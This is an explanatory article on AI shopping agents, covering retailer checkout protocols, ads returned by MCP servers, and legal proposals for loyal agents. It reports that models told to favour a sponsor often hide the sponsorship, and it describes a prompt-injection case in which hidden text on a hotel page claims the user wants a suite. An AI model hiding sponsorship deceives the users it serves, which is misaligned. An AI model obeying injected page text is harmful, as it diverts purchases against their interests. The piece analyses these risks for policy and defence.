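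Other large retailers have been more willing to accept agents. A *commerce protocol* is a shared format in which a shop sends an assistant its products and prices, and the assistant sends back an order and a payment. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* lists several such projects, including OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol and Microsoft's Copilot Checkout.

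OpenAI used its protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. At the launch in September 2025, OpenAI said that shops would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that this would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But if several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would take into account whether each shop offered Instant Checkout, along with factors such as price and availability. This could help people who wanted to buy quickly, but it also favoured the shops that paid OpenAI.

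Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout from November 2025. People were about a third as likely to complete a purchase there as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*). Walmart ended the trial by March and put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Customers log in to their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart's system.

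In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets OpenAI's agents pay on websites without seeing the user's card number. The user must approve each purchase and pass a security check. The wallet is available first to American subscribers on the Pro plan. Shops can accept it with their existing payment systems, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks them to avoid blocking agents by accident.

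| Arrangement | Who selects the products | Where the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| Comet on Amazon | Perplexity's model, from pages that Amazon has ranked | Amazon's site |
| Instant Checkout | OpenAI, from products that shops supplied | ChatGPT |
| Sparky inside ChatGPT | Walmart | Walmart's system |
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI's agent, from pages that the shop has ranked | The shop's site |

Agreements make purchases more dependable, since a shop that has approved an agent won't suddenly block it. They also give the shop a say in how the agent works. Sparky presumably acts for Walmart, though someone who opens it through ChatGPT may think of it as part of their own assistant. A retailer can still refuse to deal with an assistant. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes different retailers deciding whether and how to let agents in.

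### Advertising aimed at agents

Even an agent that takes orders only from its user has to read text that other people wrote. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of the page for an instruction. Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*. In an example from Educated Guesswork, a user asks for the cheapest hotel room, but a hotel's page contains a hidden message that the user has changed their mind and wants a big suite. On a site that lists many hotels, one owner could use this trick to take bookings from the others. Developers have no complete defence against it.

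Advertisers can also reach agents openly, through the tools agents use. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an assistant send a request, such as a product search, to an outside server and read the reply. For *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted public MCP servers in November 2026. Of the 101,363 that responded and listed what they offered, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads in tests.

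The ads were rare but poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads examined had an explicit sponsored label, and nearly two-thirds had links that hid their destination. Many tools changed their ads when the topic changed or the user seemed ready to buy, but none changed its labelling. Ad-blocking lists, which identify ads by the addresses of advertising companies, caught only 4.5% of the links.

Most of the ads the researchers could trace were *affiliate links*, which pay whoever runs the server a commission if the user buys something. A server can add such a link to a product it would have recommended anyway, so the link doesn't prove that the recommendation was biased. Servers that insert sponsored products are a clearer concern because they can change which products the agent sees. The researchers traced only 197 ads on nine servers to this practice. They could not check the many servers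 that require a login, so advertising may be more common than they found. They also did not test whether agents acted on the ads or told users about them.

### Proposals for loyal agents

A human agent, such as a lawyer, normally owes the client a *duty of loyalty*, which means putting the client's interests first and not taking secret commissions. Legislators could impose a similar duty on companies that provide AI agents. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has long argued that online companies should owe such duties to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business built on advertising would struggle to serve both shareholders and users.

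A court would also need some way to recognise disloyalty, since a single bad purchase could be an honest mistake. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence in a way that could help:

influence = (chance of choosing the product with the commercial arrangement) − (chance without it)

This is much like comparing ChatGPT's recommendations with and without a brand's ads running. The company behind an agent can easily run the comparison by removing a commission and repeating the same requests. Outsiders usually can't, so a duty of loyalty would require auditors with access to the system.

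The test would miss some failures unrelated to commissions. In Li and colleagues' largest marketplace, for example, the model stopped at the first acceptable product. Searching further costs money, so a law would have to specify how much searching a user, perhaps one on a free plan, is entitled to.

A strict ban on commissions would force companies to look for other income. ChatGPT has nearly 100 million paying users out of 1.2 billion a week, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so more than nine in ten people use it without paying. A milder rule could allow only one fixed fee for every shop and product. At a 3% commission, a company earns $1.80 from a $60 toaster and $1.20 from a $40 one. With a fixed fee, it would have no reason to prefer either, though it would still earn nothing if it told the user to keep the old toaster.

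Disclosure would be an easier remedy. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every ad an MCP server returns should carry a standard note with the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for selecting the ad and the link's true destination. The user's app would display the note itself, which matters because Wu, Liu and colleagues found that models told to favour a sponsor often hide the sponsorship. But the people who run the servers would have to write the notes, and most do not label their ads now. Apps could catch some omissions by checking links for affiliate codes. Even accurate labels may not protect people much, since warnings and labels had little clear effect on people choosing books with a persuasive chatbot.

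*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should have the same access rights as the person it represents. The agent would identify itself and that person to each website, which could limit how fast the agent makes requests but would not block agents in general. This would meet Amazon's demand for transparency and let Amazon investigate fraud. But a shop that can recognise agents can also show them higher prices or worse results. Identification would therefore protect users only if a rule also banned such discrimination, and regulators have taken years to enforce comparable rules on Google.

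Running the model on the user's own device would go furthest towards a user-owned agent. Users could replace the model and would no longer have to send screenshots of their shopping to a company such as Perplexity. But a laptop or phone can run only a fairly small model, which may be easier to steer. Longer reasoning helped a leading model resist steering in the tests by Li and colleagues, but it is slow on a phone. A local model would also read whatever sellers put on the page, so it would still be vulnerable to prompt injection, and the user might have to notice the attack and install the fix.
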